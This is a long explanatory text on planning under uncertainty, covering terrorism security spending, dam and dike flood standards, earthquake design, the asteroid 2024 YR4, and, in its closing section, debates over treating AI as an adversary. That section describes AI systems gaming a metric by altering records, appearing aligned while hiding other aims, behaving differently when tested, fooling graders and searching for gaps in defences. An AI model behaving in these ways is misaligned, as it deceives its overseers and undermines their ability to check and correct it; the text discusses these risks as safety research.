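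(attacks per year without the spending) × (loss per attack) × (reduction in risk).

They assumed that older security measures and a more watchful public had already cut the risk by 50%, and that the new spending removed another 45% of the original risk. Setting the benefit equal to $75 billion gives the break-even number of attacks, which is $75 billion divided by 0.45 times the loss per attack:

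| Loss per attack | Example | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Above most small successful attacks | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion | London, 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | September 11, 2001 | About 1 every 14 months |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear explosion in central Manhattan | 1 every 30 years |

The result hardly depends on the 45%. Even if the new spending had prevented every attack, it would have broken even only if there would otherwise have been 750 attacks a year, each costing $100 million.

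Mueller and Stewart blame worst-case thinking for the overspending. They describe a rating scale that the department often used to decide which places to protect. A target could get up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, plus up to 20 for the likelihood of one. A target that scored 80 and 0 would rank above one that scored 50 and 20, even though nobody expected an attack on the first. Multiplying the likelihood by the damage would have given the first target no priority.

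Overspending also had side effects. Longer airport queues led some passengers to drive instead of taking short flights, and Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that this caused 500 or more extra road deaths a year. By comparison, they estimate that Muslim extremists killed 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones after 2001. They also list the damage from Katrina that a less preoccupied department might have prevented, but they don't include it in the $75 billion.

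Attacks may have been rare because the spending worked. But Mueller and Stewart argue that, to justify current efforts by a common standard for unacceptable risk, security measures would have to be preventing more than 3,000 deaths a year in the United States. The plots that investigators uncovered would have killed far fewer, even if all of them had succeeded. Counting uncovered plots is weaker evidence for a strategic threat than for an ordinary hazard, because strong defences may also discourage plots that nobody hears about. But if each attack cost $1 billion, deterrence would have to be stopping nearly one every two days to justify the spending. Britain also seems to have faced a greater threat from its own residents while spending proportionally much less than half as much.

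Someone could also object that the calculation relies on the past, which is a poor guide to the worst attacks. A 2% yearly chance of a $5 trillion nuclear attack, plus one attack like September 11 every three years, would bring the expected loss to $167 billion a year, and the spending would break even if it reduced that loss by 45%. Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone who believes in such odds should spend the money on preventing nuclear terrorism, instead of spreading it over measures aimed mostly at much smaller attacks. That is a good reply to the budget as it stood, but a disagreement of a few percentage points about the chance of one extreme event can still decide whether a large budget is worthwhile.

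Insurance premiums give a rough check on the probabilities. In 2009 the typical terrorism premium for a $303 million property was $9,541 a year. Mueller and Stewart infer that insurers put the yearly chance of an attack on such a property below one in 30,000. The true chance could be higher, because the federal government had agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism.

The department couldn't settle the argument with its own figures. In 2010 a National Research Council committee found that, except for natural disasters, none of the department's methods of risk analysis were yet adequate to support its decisions. *Strategic Risk Management in Government* (Schanzer, Eyerman and de Rugy, 2009) gives part of the reason. Analysts had not fully developed tools for assessing risks from adversaries who adapt, or for comparing different kinds of risk, and the department had no method for measuring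 how much its programmes reduced risk. These gaps make Mueller and Stewart's numbers uncertain too. Better tools would probably not reverse their result for small and medium attacks, where the margin is very wide, but they might for the largest attacks.

Their work is consistent with Shan and Zhuang's, because a government can be right to arrange its defences as if terrorists will study them and still be wrong to spend an extra $75 billion a year on those defences.

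### When to find out first

A planner who could learn which threat was real before choosing a plan would avoid both mistakes. Without that knowledge, the better of the two plans still has an expected extra loss of (1 − p)A or pB, whichever is smaller. Certain knowledge is therefore worth

min((1 − p)A, pB).

This value is largest when p is at the break-even probability, where it equals AB/(A + B). For the depot and the market, with storms hitting the depot 80% of the time, the largest value is about 12, or nearly a third of the loss under the minimax division. If a saboteur is 10% likely, the value falls to 2.25.

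Even fairly accurate information can be worthless, because it may not change the decision. Suppose an investigator can tell a saboteur from a run of bad luck 80% of the time. If the town thinks the two equally likely, following the investigator's advice cuts the expected extra loss from 11.25 to 4.8. If the town initially thinks a saboteur is only 10% likely, a report of sabotage raises the probability to just 31%. That is still below the 53% threshold, so the town would protect the depot whatever the investigator concluded, and it shouldn't pay for the investigation.

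A good compromise plan also reduces the value of learning whether the attacker is strategic. In the rebuilt case from Shan and Zhuang, where the chance of a strategic attacker is 27%, knowing for certain is worth $9.8 million to a government that can choose only between the two extreme plans, but about $5.3 million to one that can choose the best compromise.

Nikoofal and Gümüs, in *On the Value of Terrorist's Private Information in Government's Defensive Resource Allocation*, compare this knowledge with knowing which target a non-strategic attacker prefers. In their model, both types of attacker adjust their effort to the defences, but only the strategic attacker considers the defences when choosing a target. The non-strategic attacker never gives up on its preferred target, whereas the strategic attacker gives up on a target once the defender has spent λv there, where v is the target's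 worth to that attacker and λ measures how effective attacks are.

They argue that learning the attacker's type is generally worth more than learning its favourite target, because the best plans against the two types differ so much and because a defender who knows the attacker is strategic can also influence where it goes. Both kinds of information lose their value when the budget is large enough. With two units of protection, for example, the harbour town could make the depot and the market completely safe and would not need to know who caused the damage.

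The town could use the attacks to infer whether it faces storms or a saboteur. Suppose it fully protects the depot, and storms would hit the market 20% of the time. A saboteur would hit the market every time, so each strike there multiplies the odds of a saboteur by five. Starting from 10%, the probability rises to 36% after one strike and 74% after two. The town should then switch to the minimax division, but by that point it has lost 60 in each strike.

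Under the minimax division, the town may learn nothing about whether there is a saboteur. A saboteur does the same damage at either site, so it can match the weather's pattern exactly by striking the depot 80% of the time. It gains from this if the town eventually decides that there is no saboteur and moves all the protection back to the depot.

Real attacks are also hard to classify. Nikoofal and Gümüs note that New York and Boston were among the areas that received the most homeland security money between 2000 and 2008, and suggest that the September 11 attackers may therefore have chosen their targets regardless of defences. But most of that money came after the attacks, and partly because of them, so it is weak evidence of what the attackers saw when they chose.

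## Worst-case standards for floods, earthquakes and asteroids

Planners often prepare for storms, earthquakes and asteroids as if an adversary had chosen where they strike. For more than 75 years, American engineers have designed major dams and nuclear plants for the most extreme rainfall they think possible, without first estimating its probability. They have some good reasons. A century of records is little help in estimating the probability of a flood that might come once in 100,000 years, and a town can't rely on trial and error when a single dam failure could be catastrophic. The dam's owner pays for a larger spillway, while people downstream bear most of the risk of a small one. A regulator can also check a fixed worst case more easily than a disputed probability. But the weather is still not an adversary, and Dutch engineers facing a similar hazard worked from probabilities instead.

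### The probable maximum flood

The American standard is the *probable maximum flood*, which results from the most severe combination of weather and ground conditions that is reasonably possible in a river basin. It starts from the *probable maximum precipitation*, traditionally the greatest depth of rain that is physically possible over a given area and time. *Determination of the Probable Maximum Flood* (2001), a guide from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), explains how to get from the rain to the flood. In outline, the whole calculation has five steps:

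1. Take the largest storms on record, decide which of them could have struck this basin, and scale up their rain to the wettest air possible. If a storm dropped 400 millimetres from air holding 50 millimetres of water, and the air there could hold 65, the scaled rainfall is 400 × 65/50 = 520 millimetres.
2. Place the storm where it does the most harm. Centring it on the basin usually gives the largest volume of water, but a storm nearer the dam may push the reservoir higher, so engineers test several positions.
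3. Put the heaviest six hours of rain between the halfway and two-thirds points of the storm, and assume that the soil is already saturated and absorbs water at its slowest rate.
4. Start with a high reservoir, for example at its normal yearly maximum.
5. Calculate how fast water reaches the reservoir and how much the spillways can release. This gives the highest water level and the largest outflow.

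This is a minimax calculation in which the storm is chosen with knowledge of the basin. But the guide is also meant "to avoid compounding of conservatism". Engineers following it assume that dams upstream will hold, and they generally combine the maximum rain with a snowpack expected once in 100 years, not the deepest possible. West of the Continental Divide, they test two cases, one with the maximum rain on 100-year snow and one with 100-year rain on the maximum snow. That is in effect a budget of uncertainty of one, since only rain or snow takes its worst value in each case.

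### Replacing the upper limit with a probability

The method depends on rainfall having an upper limit. The US National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) found no compelling physical or statistical case that one exists, and noted that storms have exceeded some of the official maximums. The estimates also rely heavily on a few old storms and on judgement about where else they could have occurred. One of these storms dropped 780 millimetres of rain in four and a half hours at Smethport, Pennsylvania, in July 1942, according to a measurement made with a mason jar. Estimates for much of the eastern United States depend strongly on how far from Smethport engineers think that storm could have struck.

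The committee recommended redefining the probable maximum precipitation as a depth of rain that, in a specified climate period, has an extremely low probability of being exceeded in any year. It roughly estimated that the current values have a yearly probability of being exceeded of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. Some of that range may reflect poor estimates, but the range suggests that two dams built to the same worst-case standard can differ greatly in safety.

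The committee left the choice of probability to federal and state agencies but warned them against setting it too high. The country has more than 16,000 dams whose failure would probably kill people. If each had a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of catastrophic failure, roughly two would fail in an average year. At 1 in a million, one would fail about every 60 years.

A probability also lets an owner compare the benefit of a stronger dam with its price, which the old definition does not allow. Suppose an upgrade lowers the yearly chance of failure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, and a failure would cost $1 billion. The upgrade prevents an average loss of $99,000 a year, which is worth about $2.5 million today at a discount rate of 4%. An upgrade costing $20 million would pay for itself only if a failure cost more than about $8 billion, which may well be true of a dam above a city but probably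 not of one above farmland.

Estimating such small probabilities is hard because rainfall records cover a century or two at most. The committee's long-term solution is to run detailed climate models many times and count the extreme storms they produce. It acknowledged that the models are not yet good enough, but thought usable results were possible within a decade. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has started the work, and Mahoney (2026), in *Project Updates*, expects the first of its long simulations to finish by mid-2027. The schedule runs to 2030, but the initial funding was due to end in September 2026. In the meantime, engineers have other guidance on estimating flood probabilities, such as FERC's *Probabilistic Flood Hazard Analysis* (2020).

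Damage from under-design is much easier to document than the costs of over-design, because nobody investigates a spillway that never fills. A count of disasters will therefore make every standard look too low. In 2015 more than 50 dams burst in South Carolina after a storm dropped over 41 centimetres of rain in six hours, according to *Expert Panel Recommends Major Update for Key Rainfall Metric*. Many of those dams were small and privately owned, so their failure is poor evidence about dams built for the probable maximum flood.

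### Van Dantzig's dikes

On 1 February 1953, a storm surge broke the sea dikes of the southwestern Netherlands in 67 places. More than 1,800 people died, and the damage came to between 1.5 and 2 billion guilders, about a tenth of the country's yearly output. Engineers had traditionally built dikes to withstand the highest flood yet seen. They could not build for the largest possible flood, because a Dutch committee appointed in 1940 had already concluded that floods have no upper limit that is useful in practice. Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, instead asked which dike height would have the lowest total cost.

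The mathematician David van Dantzig used a pattern in the records from Hook of Holland, where the yearly chance of a high tide above a given level fell exponentially as the level rose. If the present chance of flooding is p₀, raising the dike by x metres reduces it to p₀e^(−αx), where α measures how quickly floods become rarer with height. Let k be the cost of each extra metre, V the damage from a flood and δ the yearly discount rate. Apart from fixed costs, the total to minimise is

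kx + p₀Ve^(−αx)/δ.

The second term is the sum that, invested at the rate δ, would pay for the average flood damage every year for ever. At the best height, one more centimetre of dike costs exactly as much as the damage it prevents. Setting the derivative to zero gives

k = αp₀Ve^(−αx)/δ, so x = (1/α) ln(αp₀V/(δk)).

As an example, take α = 2.6 per metre, p₀ = 0.0038, V = 10 billion guilders, k = 42 million guilders and δ = 2%. These are van Dantzig's most cautious values. The fraction inside the logarithm is then 98.8 million divided by 840,000, or about 118, and

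x = ln(118)/2.6 = 1.83 metres.

The yearly chance of a flood falls from 1 in 263 to about 1 in 31,000. This reduction costs the town 77 million guilders, excluding fixed costs, and lowers the present value of its expected flood damage from 1.9 billion guilders to 16 million.

The same formula gives the cost of choosing the wrong height:

| Height compared with the best | Change in building cost (million guilders) | Change in expected damage (million guilders) | Net loss (million guilders) |
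|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre too high | +42 | −15 | 27 |
| 1 metre too low | −42 | +201 | 159 |

A planner who is unsure of the best height should build somewhat higher than the central estimate, because building too low costs more than building too high by the same amount. This reasoning doesn't require assuming the worst about the sea.

Van Dantzig did use minimax for the constants, most of which were poorly known. He took the highest reasonable values of p₀ and V, the lowest of α, k and the discount rate, and the fastest rate at which the dikes might sink. He also doubled V to allow for lost lives and disruption. This gave a height of 6.73 metres, 2.48 metres above the existing dikes. But he called this combination "rather pessimistic" and judged that about 6.00 metres was safe enough. At 42 million guilders a metre, the extra 0.73 metres would cost about 31 million.

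Doubling the damage estimate V adds only 27 centimetres to the best height, because V appears inside a logarithm. The value of α matters more, and van Dantzig had to estimate it from records beginning in 1888. When his colleagues looked only at storms that had followed similar paths to the most dangerous ones, the rise in water level that halves the chance of flooding went from 21 to 25 centimetres. That would add 23 centimetres to the dike in the example. Extending such a line from decades of data to a flood expected once in 31,000 years is uncertain, and van Dantzig pointed out that the highest recorded floods were persistently higher than the line predicted.

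### Dutch standards today

This work became the basis of Dutch flood law. *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* describes older legal standards ranging from 1 in 1,250 a year along the upper Rhine and Meuse to 1 in 10,000 around Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague. These standards gave more protection to places with more to lose, which a standard based on a single worst-case flood would not have done.

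Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, found an error in how van Dantzig had treated economic growth. Van Dantzig's solution returned the chance of flooding to the same level after each round of dike building. But the formula above gives the optimal chance of flooding as δk/(αV), so it should halve whenever the value behind the dikes doubles. Eijgenraam's solution keeps the expected yearly damage within a fixed range, so a richer country should build safer dikes.

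In 2017 the Netherlands replaced its old standards, which specified a water level that dikes had to withstand, with new ones that limit the chance of a flood for each stretch of dike. Most of the limits are between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000 a year, and the dikes have to meet them by 2050. The government set them partly by comparing costs and benefits, but it also decided that nobody living behind a dike should face a yearly chance of more than 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood. That rule protects people in thinly populated areas, where a calculation based on total damage might justify very little protection.

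### Odds that shift without aiming

A warming climate makes old flood records misleading because the probability of a flood changes over time. A standard based on past storms can therefore become too low, even if it was right when engineers set it. The weather is still not an adversary, because the probabilities don't depend on the planner's choice.

Van Dantzig's calculation already included a shift of this kind. He estimated that the dikes would sink by about 0.7 metres a century relative to the sea, partly because melting ice was raising the water. With α = 2.6, that multiplies the chance of a flood by about six each century. He proposed raising the dikes again at regular intervals, which works because the sea's behaviour doesn't depend on the building schedule.

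The National Academies recommended a similar approach for rainfall. Estimates would be tied to a stated climate period and adjusted for rising temperatures until better models are ready. A federal law reproduced by FindLaw calls for a plan to update the estimates within six years of the committee's report and at least every ten years after that, with each update accounting for changing conditions. If a dam would be very expensive to enlarge later, its owner has good reason to add a margin now, but its size should depend on how fast the odds of extreme rainfall may change.

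### Two ways to assess earthquakes

Earthquake engineers have argued for decades about whether to design for the worst case or use probabilities. In a *deterministic* assessment, the engineer finds the largest earthquake that each nearby fault could plausibly produce, calculates the shaking each would cause at the site, and designs for the strongest shaking. Two earthquakes of the same size can shake a site very differently, so engineers often choose a level of shaking that 84% of such earthquakes would not exceed.

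The *probabilistic* method, which the engineer Allin Cornell introduced in 1968, also counts how often earthquakes happen. The yearly rate of shaking stronger than a is

λ(a) = Σ νᵢ P(shaking > a | earthquake i),

where νᵢ is the yearly rate of earthquakes of type i. The engineer picks an acceptable rate, commonly 1 in 2,475 a year (about 2% in 50 years), and finds the shaking that matches it.

Suppose a site has a distant fault that breaks every 200 years and typically causes shaking of 0.3 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A nearby fault typically causes 0.6 g. Shaking varies naturally, and one standard deviation multiplies or divides these figures by about 1.8. The table compares the two methods when the nearby fault rarely breaks and when it often does.

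| How often the near fault breaks | Deterministic design level | Probabilistic design level |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10,000 years | 1.09 g | 0.72 g |
| Every 100 years | 1.09 g | 1.72 g |

The deterministic, or worst-case, level is the same in both rows because it doesn't depend on how often the fault breaks. In the first row, it requires a much stronger building for an earthquake that will probably not happen for thousands of years. In the second, the worst-case method is the less cautious one, because a fault that breaks often has many chances to produce unusually strong shaking. American building codes broadly use the lower figure near very active faults to keep requirements from becoming extreme.

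Supporters of the deterministic method argue that earthquake rates are too uncertain to rely on so heavily. Instruments have recorded earthquakes for little more than a century, and some faults move only once in several thousand years. An engineer can also explain a design based on a particular earthquake on a particular fault, whereas a probabilistic design level combines many possible earthquakes and may not match any of them. They say a dam or a nuclear plant should survive the largest earthquake its nearest fault can produce.

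Supporters of the probabilistic method reply that the "largest plausible" earthquake is also a matter of judgement, as is the choice of the 84% level, which the shaking from one in six of those earthquakes would exceed. Without knowing how often such earthquakes happen, nobody can say whether money would save more lives if spent on one building or another. The probabilistic argument seems stronger where faults are active enough for engineers to estimate their earthquake rates. A deterministic scenario is a useful check where those rates are almost unknown, because the estimated probability may be little better than a guess.

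Neither method can account for an earthquake that its users have left out. Japan's national hazard maps were probabilistic, while the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant used chosen scenarios to plan for tsunamis. Neither the maps nor the scenarios included an earthquake as large as the magnitude 9 earthquake that struck off the Tohoku coast in 2011. The plant was prepared for a tsunami about 6 metres high, but the one that arrived was about 14 metres high.

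Memphis, Tennessee, may be an example of the opposite mistake. Very large earthquakes struck the region in 1811 and 1812, but they seem to be rare there. In 2003 the seismologist Seth Stein and colleagues argued that making new buildings in Memphis nearly as strong as those in California would probably cost more than the damage it prevented. Supporters of the stricter code thought the extra building costs would be much lower. The two sides also disagreed about how often such earthquakes recur, so they were disputing the numbers in an expected-loss calculation.

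### The asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers can often do what flood and earthquake planners can't, which is to find out years in advance whether a particular disaster will happen. A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres across, on 27 December 2024. Early calculations gave it a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA, records what followed:

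| Date | Estimated chance of hitting Earth | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% | Routine tracking |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | More observations with large telescopes |
| 28 January | 1.2% | NASA notifies other US agencies |
| 29 January | 1.3% | First formal international warning |
| 5 February | 1.6% | Space agencies defer mission planning |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Observations continue |
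| 20 February | Below 1% | Observations continue |
| 24 February | Negligible | NASA reports that the threat is over |

The probability rose even though the asteroid was always going to miss. In a simplified picture, the asteroid could pass anywhere along a line 1.27 million kilometres long, and Earth, which is 12,700 kilometres wide, covers 1% of that line. Better observations shorten the line. If it shrinks to 410,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the probability is 3.1%. Once the line no longer includes Earth, the probability falls to almost zero. According to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026), observations in the second half of February, after a break for the full moon, brought the probability down.

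Planners should not expect a rise like this to continue. If the estimates are well calibrated, at most a third of the asteroids with a 1% chance of impact will ever reach 3%, and 97% of those that do will still miss.

The responses followed thresholds agreed in advance. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a warning when an object more than 10 metres across has more than a 1% chance of impact. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), through which space agencies coordinate, considers missions if the object is also larger than 50 metres and the impact would come within 50 years. 2024 YR4 met these thresholds, but SMPAG decided on 31 January, and again on 5 February, that it was too early to recommend a mission. It planned to reconsider by early May, when the asteroid would fade from view. NASA decided not to publish a map of the places at risk.

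The asteroid still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon when it faded from view. Astronomers generally expected to wait until 2028 to see it again, but the James Webb Space Telescope found it in February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) predicts that it will pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) confirms that the asteroid threatens neither the Moon nor Earth.

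### When waiting for data is sound

Waiting made sense because an asteroid's orbit stays the same whether or not anyone is preparing, so the town would lose only preparation time. A saboteur, by contrast, could learn that the town would decide in May and strike in April.

Let p be the chance of impact, C the cost of a deflection mission and L the damage from an impact. Suppose that waiting will settle whether the asteroid will hit, but will lower the mission's chance of success by q. With probability 1 − p, waiting saves the cost of an unnecessary mission. It also adds pqL to the expected damage. It is therefore better to wait when

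pqL < (1 − p)C.

Suppose a mission costs $500 million and an impact would do $100 billion of damage. At the 1.6% impact probability estimated on 5 February, waiting is better unless it lowers the mission's chance of success by more than 31 percentage points. At the peak probability of 3.1%, the limit is about 16 points. A three-month delay out of nearly eight years would probably lower the chance of success by much less than either limit, and Borzych reports that planners expected to lose little time.

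The decision would have been harder if the observations had ended before showing whether the asteroid would hit. Astronomers would have expected no new data until 2028, only four years before the possible impact. If waiting that long would have cut a mission's chance of success from 80% to zero, the same figures would justify starting one at any impact probability above about 0.6%. In a simulated threat, SMPAG (2023) advised countries to develop and launch a reconnaissance mission quickly. Such a mission provides information sooner and costs less than a full deflection.

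Better instruments can also settle such questions sooner. Borzych quotes a radar specialist who thought the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico would probably have ruled out the impact early on if it had not collapsed in 2020. In 2026, Webb's observations settled the question of a lunar impact two years before telescopes on the ground could have.

### Deflection as a weapon

In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued that building asteroid defences too early could be more dangerous than waiting. They supported a telescope survey to find large asteroids, at an estimated cost of $300 million, but opposed building the means to deflect them before anyone had found a threat. Impacts large enough to disrupt civilisation happen every few hundred thousand years, and a survey would probably give decades of warning. Waiting would therefore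 add almost no risk, and later technology would probably be cheaper and safer.

They worried mainly about misuse. A country that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push a harmless one towards it, though they thought this would be somewhat harder. They calculated that nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could steer one known asteroid, 1991 OA, into Earth in 2070. Once a survey had found most of the estimated 2,000 large asteroids, an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable one and redirect it.

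Deflection technology would add the risk of deliberate impacts to a hazard that had been purely natural. Sagan and Ostro put the natural rate of global impact catastrophes at about one every 500,000 years. Even a defence that stopped every natural impact would raise the total risk if the yearly chance of someone using it to cause an equally bad impact exceeded 1 in 500,000. Nobody can measure so small a chance, but Sagan and Ostro believed that the risk of misuse was probably much higher than the natural risk, pointing to the dictators of the twentieth century.

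Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* takes the opposite view. One reason for doubt is that an asteroid makes a poor weapon. It might take years to arrive, other countries could see it coming and try to deflect it, and a state able to move one would probably already have nuclear missiles. These points apply less to someone who wants to kill indiscriminately, the case that most troubled Sagan and Ostro.

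Sagan and Ostro's argument for waiting is also weaker for smaller asteroids and for comets. 2024 YR4 was too small to threaten civilisation but could have destroyed part of a city, and it gave less than eight years of warning. Sagan and Ostro acknowledged that comets from the outer solar system might give only a few months' warning, but thought a defence against them was unaffordable and would create unacceptable risks of its own. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. This method needs no nuclear explosives and is too weak to turn most large asteroids into weapons, so it offers some protection against objects like 2024 YR4 with much less of the danger that Sagan and Ostro described.

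## The arguments over treating AI as an adversary

Planners know that an asteroid can't react to a telescope and that terrorists do react to metal detectors, but researchers disagree about which kind of threat artificial intelligence is. Some expect AI systems to fail by chance, much as dams and levees do. Others expect future systems to work against the people trying to control them, in which case a plan that assumes chance failures could fail badly.

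### Accidents, misuse and misalignment

In an *accident*, an AI system fails at the job its makers gave it, as when software that schedules the harbour's ships misreads a tide table. In *misuse*, a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, as when a thief uses one to write convincing emails to the harbour's accountant. In *misalignment*, a system pursues an aim its makers or users did not intend. For example, a system told to cut ships' waiting times might alter their arrival records.

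The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make similar distinctions in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They add arms races, in which competitors deploy AI with too little oversight, and slower social harms such as rising inequality.

Accidents, such as a shipwreck caused by a misprinted tide table, happen mostly by chance, but misuse clearly involves an adversary. A thief who sends fraudulent emails to a harbour's staff can read the harbour's security advice and write different emails to get around it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they would put the main defences where the attack arrives, such as email filters and staff training.

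Whether to treat misaligned AI as an adversary is disputed, and the usual terms don't settle the question. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that an "AI accident" was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Christiano was warning of a takeover by AI systems with goals of their own. The makers of such a system would have created it by accident, but once it was running, it would be their opponent.

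### Five reasons to plan for the worst

AI safety researchers give at least five reasons for assuming the worst, and people often slide from one to another without noticing.

*Something is optimising against the planner.* A hostile system that knows what its inspectors look for will choose the one harmful plan in a thousand that they would miss, so their ability to catch the other 999 offers little protection.

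*Most of the options are bad.* If most of the models that training could produce are unsafe, a random draw will usually give an unsafe one, even if nobody intends it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that there are more ways for training to produce a model that only appears to share its makers' aims than one that reliably does. If half the possible models were safe, a random draw would give a safe one half the time.

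*The planner wants a general solution.* Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody is listening. A code that is secure under that assumption is also secure in every easier case.

*Effort does most good in the harder scenarios.* Suppose the chance of success, s, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as research advances. A little extra progress then raises s in proportion to s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when s is 50% and about 0.01 when s is 1% or 99%. The same work therefore does about 25 times as much good when s is 50%. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely should study scenarios that are worse than expected, and someone who thinks it nearly certain should study better ones. The calculation leaves out how many people already work on each scenario.

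*Many unlikely failures add up.* If a project could fail in 100 independent ways, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Removing half of the possible failures lowers that chance to about 40%.

These reasons call for different answers when a critic says that the feared scenario is far-fetched:

| Reason | Answer to "that is far-fetched" |
|---|---|
| Something is optimising against the planner | It would be a strange thing to happen by chance, but a powerful search is looking for it. The critic has to show that there is no such search, or that it would find nothing. |
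| Most of the options are bad | It isn't far-fetched. The dispute is about how common the bad options are. |
| The planner wants a general solution | It may well be unlikely, but a solution that works there should work in easier cases too. |
| Effort does most good in the harder scenarios | It is worse than expected, but that is where extra work changes the result most. |
| Many unlikely failures add up | This one probably won't happen, but it is worth preventing along with the others. |

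Only the first reason involves an adversary. If most of the options are bad, minimizing expected loss already leads to caution, without minimax. The last three reasons don't require the planner to think the scenario is likely. A researcher can reasonably study a hostile AI for the cryptographer's reason, but a government would be wrong to treat that research method as a forecast and budget as if hostile AI were certain.

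### An unaimed process and an aimed result

Developers make an AI model by *training*, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs score better. Training can produce a hostile model, but it isn't designed to. The risk at this stage therefore depends on how common hostile models are among the possible results, not just on whether any exist. This means an imperfect test can still be very useful. If 10% of the models that training might produce are hostile, and a test rejects 80% of those and none of the others, the chance that a model which passes is hostile falls to about 2.2%.

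Closing most of the gaps in a system's defences does less to stop a hostile model that already exists than to stop accidents, because the model will search for the gaps that remain. Suppose there are 100 gaps and engineers close 90. An accident that strikes one of the 100 places at random now gets through only a tenth of the time, but a hostile model that can find any one of the remaining ten is barely hindered.

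People who always think in worst cases will therefore make the mistake of rejecting a training method merely because it could conceivably produce a hostile model. Always thinking in averages is also a mistake, because it leads people to trust a defence that stops most, but not all, of what such a model might try.

The boundary is less clear in practice. Training continues after a model has begun to behave in recognisable ways, and a model that could tell what its trainers wanted might influence its own later training. Training also favours whatever scores well, including behaviour that merely fools the grader. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made this point alongside Christiano in Toronto, saying that producing answers people like is not the same as pursuing the goals they intended.

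Optimisation can find weak spots without any hostility, so a planner with no enemy can still face something more troublesome than chance. Most people who use software don't want to break it, but trying to get something done often leads them into cases the programmers never considered. Similarly, the best solution to a linear program tends to lie at a corner of the permitted set.

### The security mindset and its critics

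Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, argues that AI developers need what computer security experts call a *security mindset*. An ordinary careful engineer lists the possible attacks and blocks each one, but an engineer with this mindset assumes the list is incomplete. They therefore look for a design whose safety depends on very few assumptions and try to show that it has no gaps. Yudkowsky also argues that if a capable system is looking for disastrous actions, it doesn't matter that they are only a tiny share of the actions it could take.

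This is a strong argument about a hostile system that already exists, but it is much less informative about how likely training is to produce one. How much precaution it justifies also depends on the system's abilities. A researcher who expects AI to improve gradually has less reason to guard against a system that discovers new physics before anyone notices it is dangerous.

Other researchers object that most worst-case assumptions make the problem impossible. In machine learning, the "no free lunch" theorems show that all prediction methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible pattern in the data. A method can do well only if the world has some structure that suits it. A researcher who demands safety in every conceivable world may therefore be unable to build anything. These critics prefer assumptions drawn from experiments with existing systems, and they expect many of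 those assumptions to hold for far more capable systems.

The objection holds against demanding good results in every world, but some worst-case goals are more modest. The harbour couldn't guarantee good repairs against an adversary, but it could guarantee low regret. For an AI system, never deliberately harming its users might be an equally modest goal, though nobody has shown that it is achievable. A planner can also assume the worst about one thing, such as the system's intentions, and make ordinary estimates of everything else. This works like a budget of uncertainty, and it seems a better use of the security mindset than assuming the worst about everything.

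### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think that treating AI as an adversary is the wrong starting point. They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, whose effects depended on how quickly people and organisations adapted, and not that it is trivial or predictable. They write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

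The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. Its example is the asteroid 2024 YR4. Astronomers took a 3% chance of impact seriously while they waited for better evidence, so the comparison doesn't show that the risk is small. It also depends on evidence improving with time, as it did for the asteroid, but an AI system that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it.

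Critics of treating AI as an adversary mainly argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This argument is convincing for a system that takes orders too literally, but less so for one that understands what its testers want and behaves well until it has more power.

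Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on several layers of defence outside the model. These are real advantages, and few defenders have ever been able to examine an adversary's thinking directly. But the argument depends on detection methods keeping up with the systems they examine.

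They also reject calculating expected losses from the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can use records of similar accidents and a poker player can use the rules of the game, but AI forecasters have neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Under the break-even rule, if the estimated chance of an adversary falls from 10% to 0.1%, missing one has to do 999 times as much harm as a false alarm, rather than nine times as much, to justify the worst-case plan.

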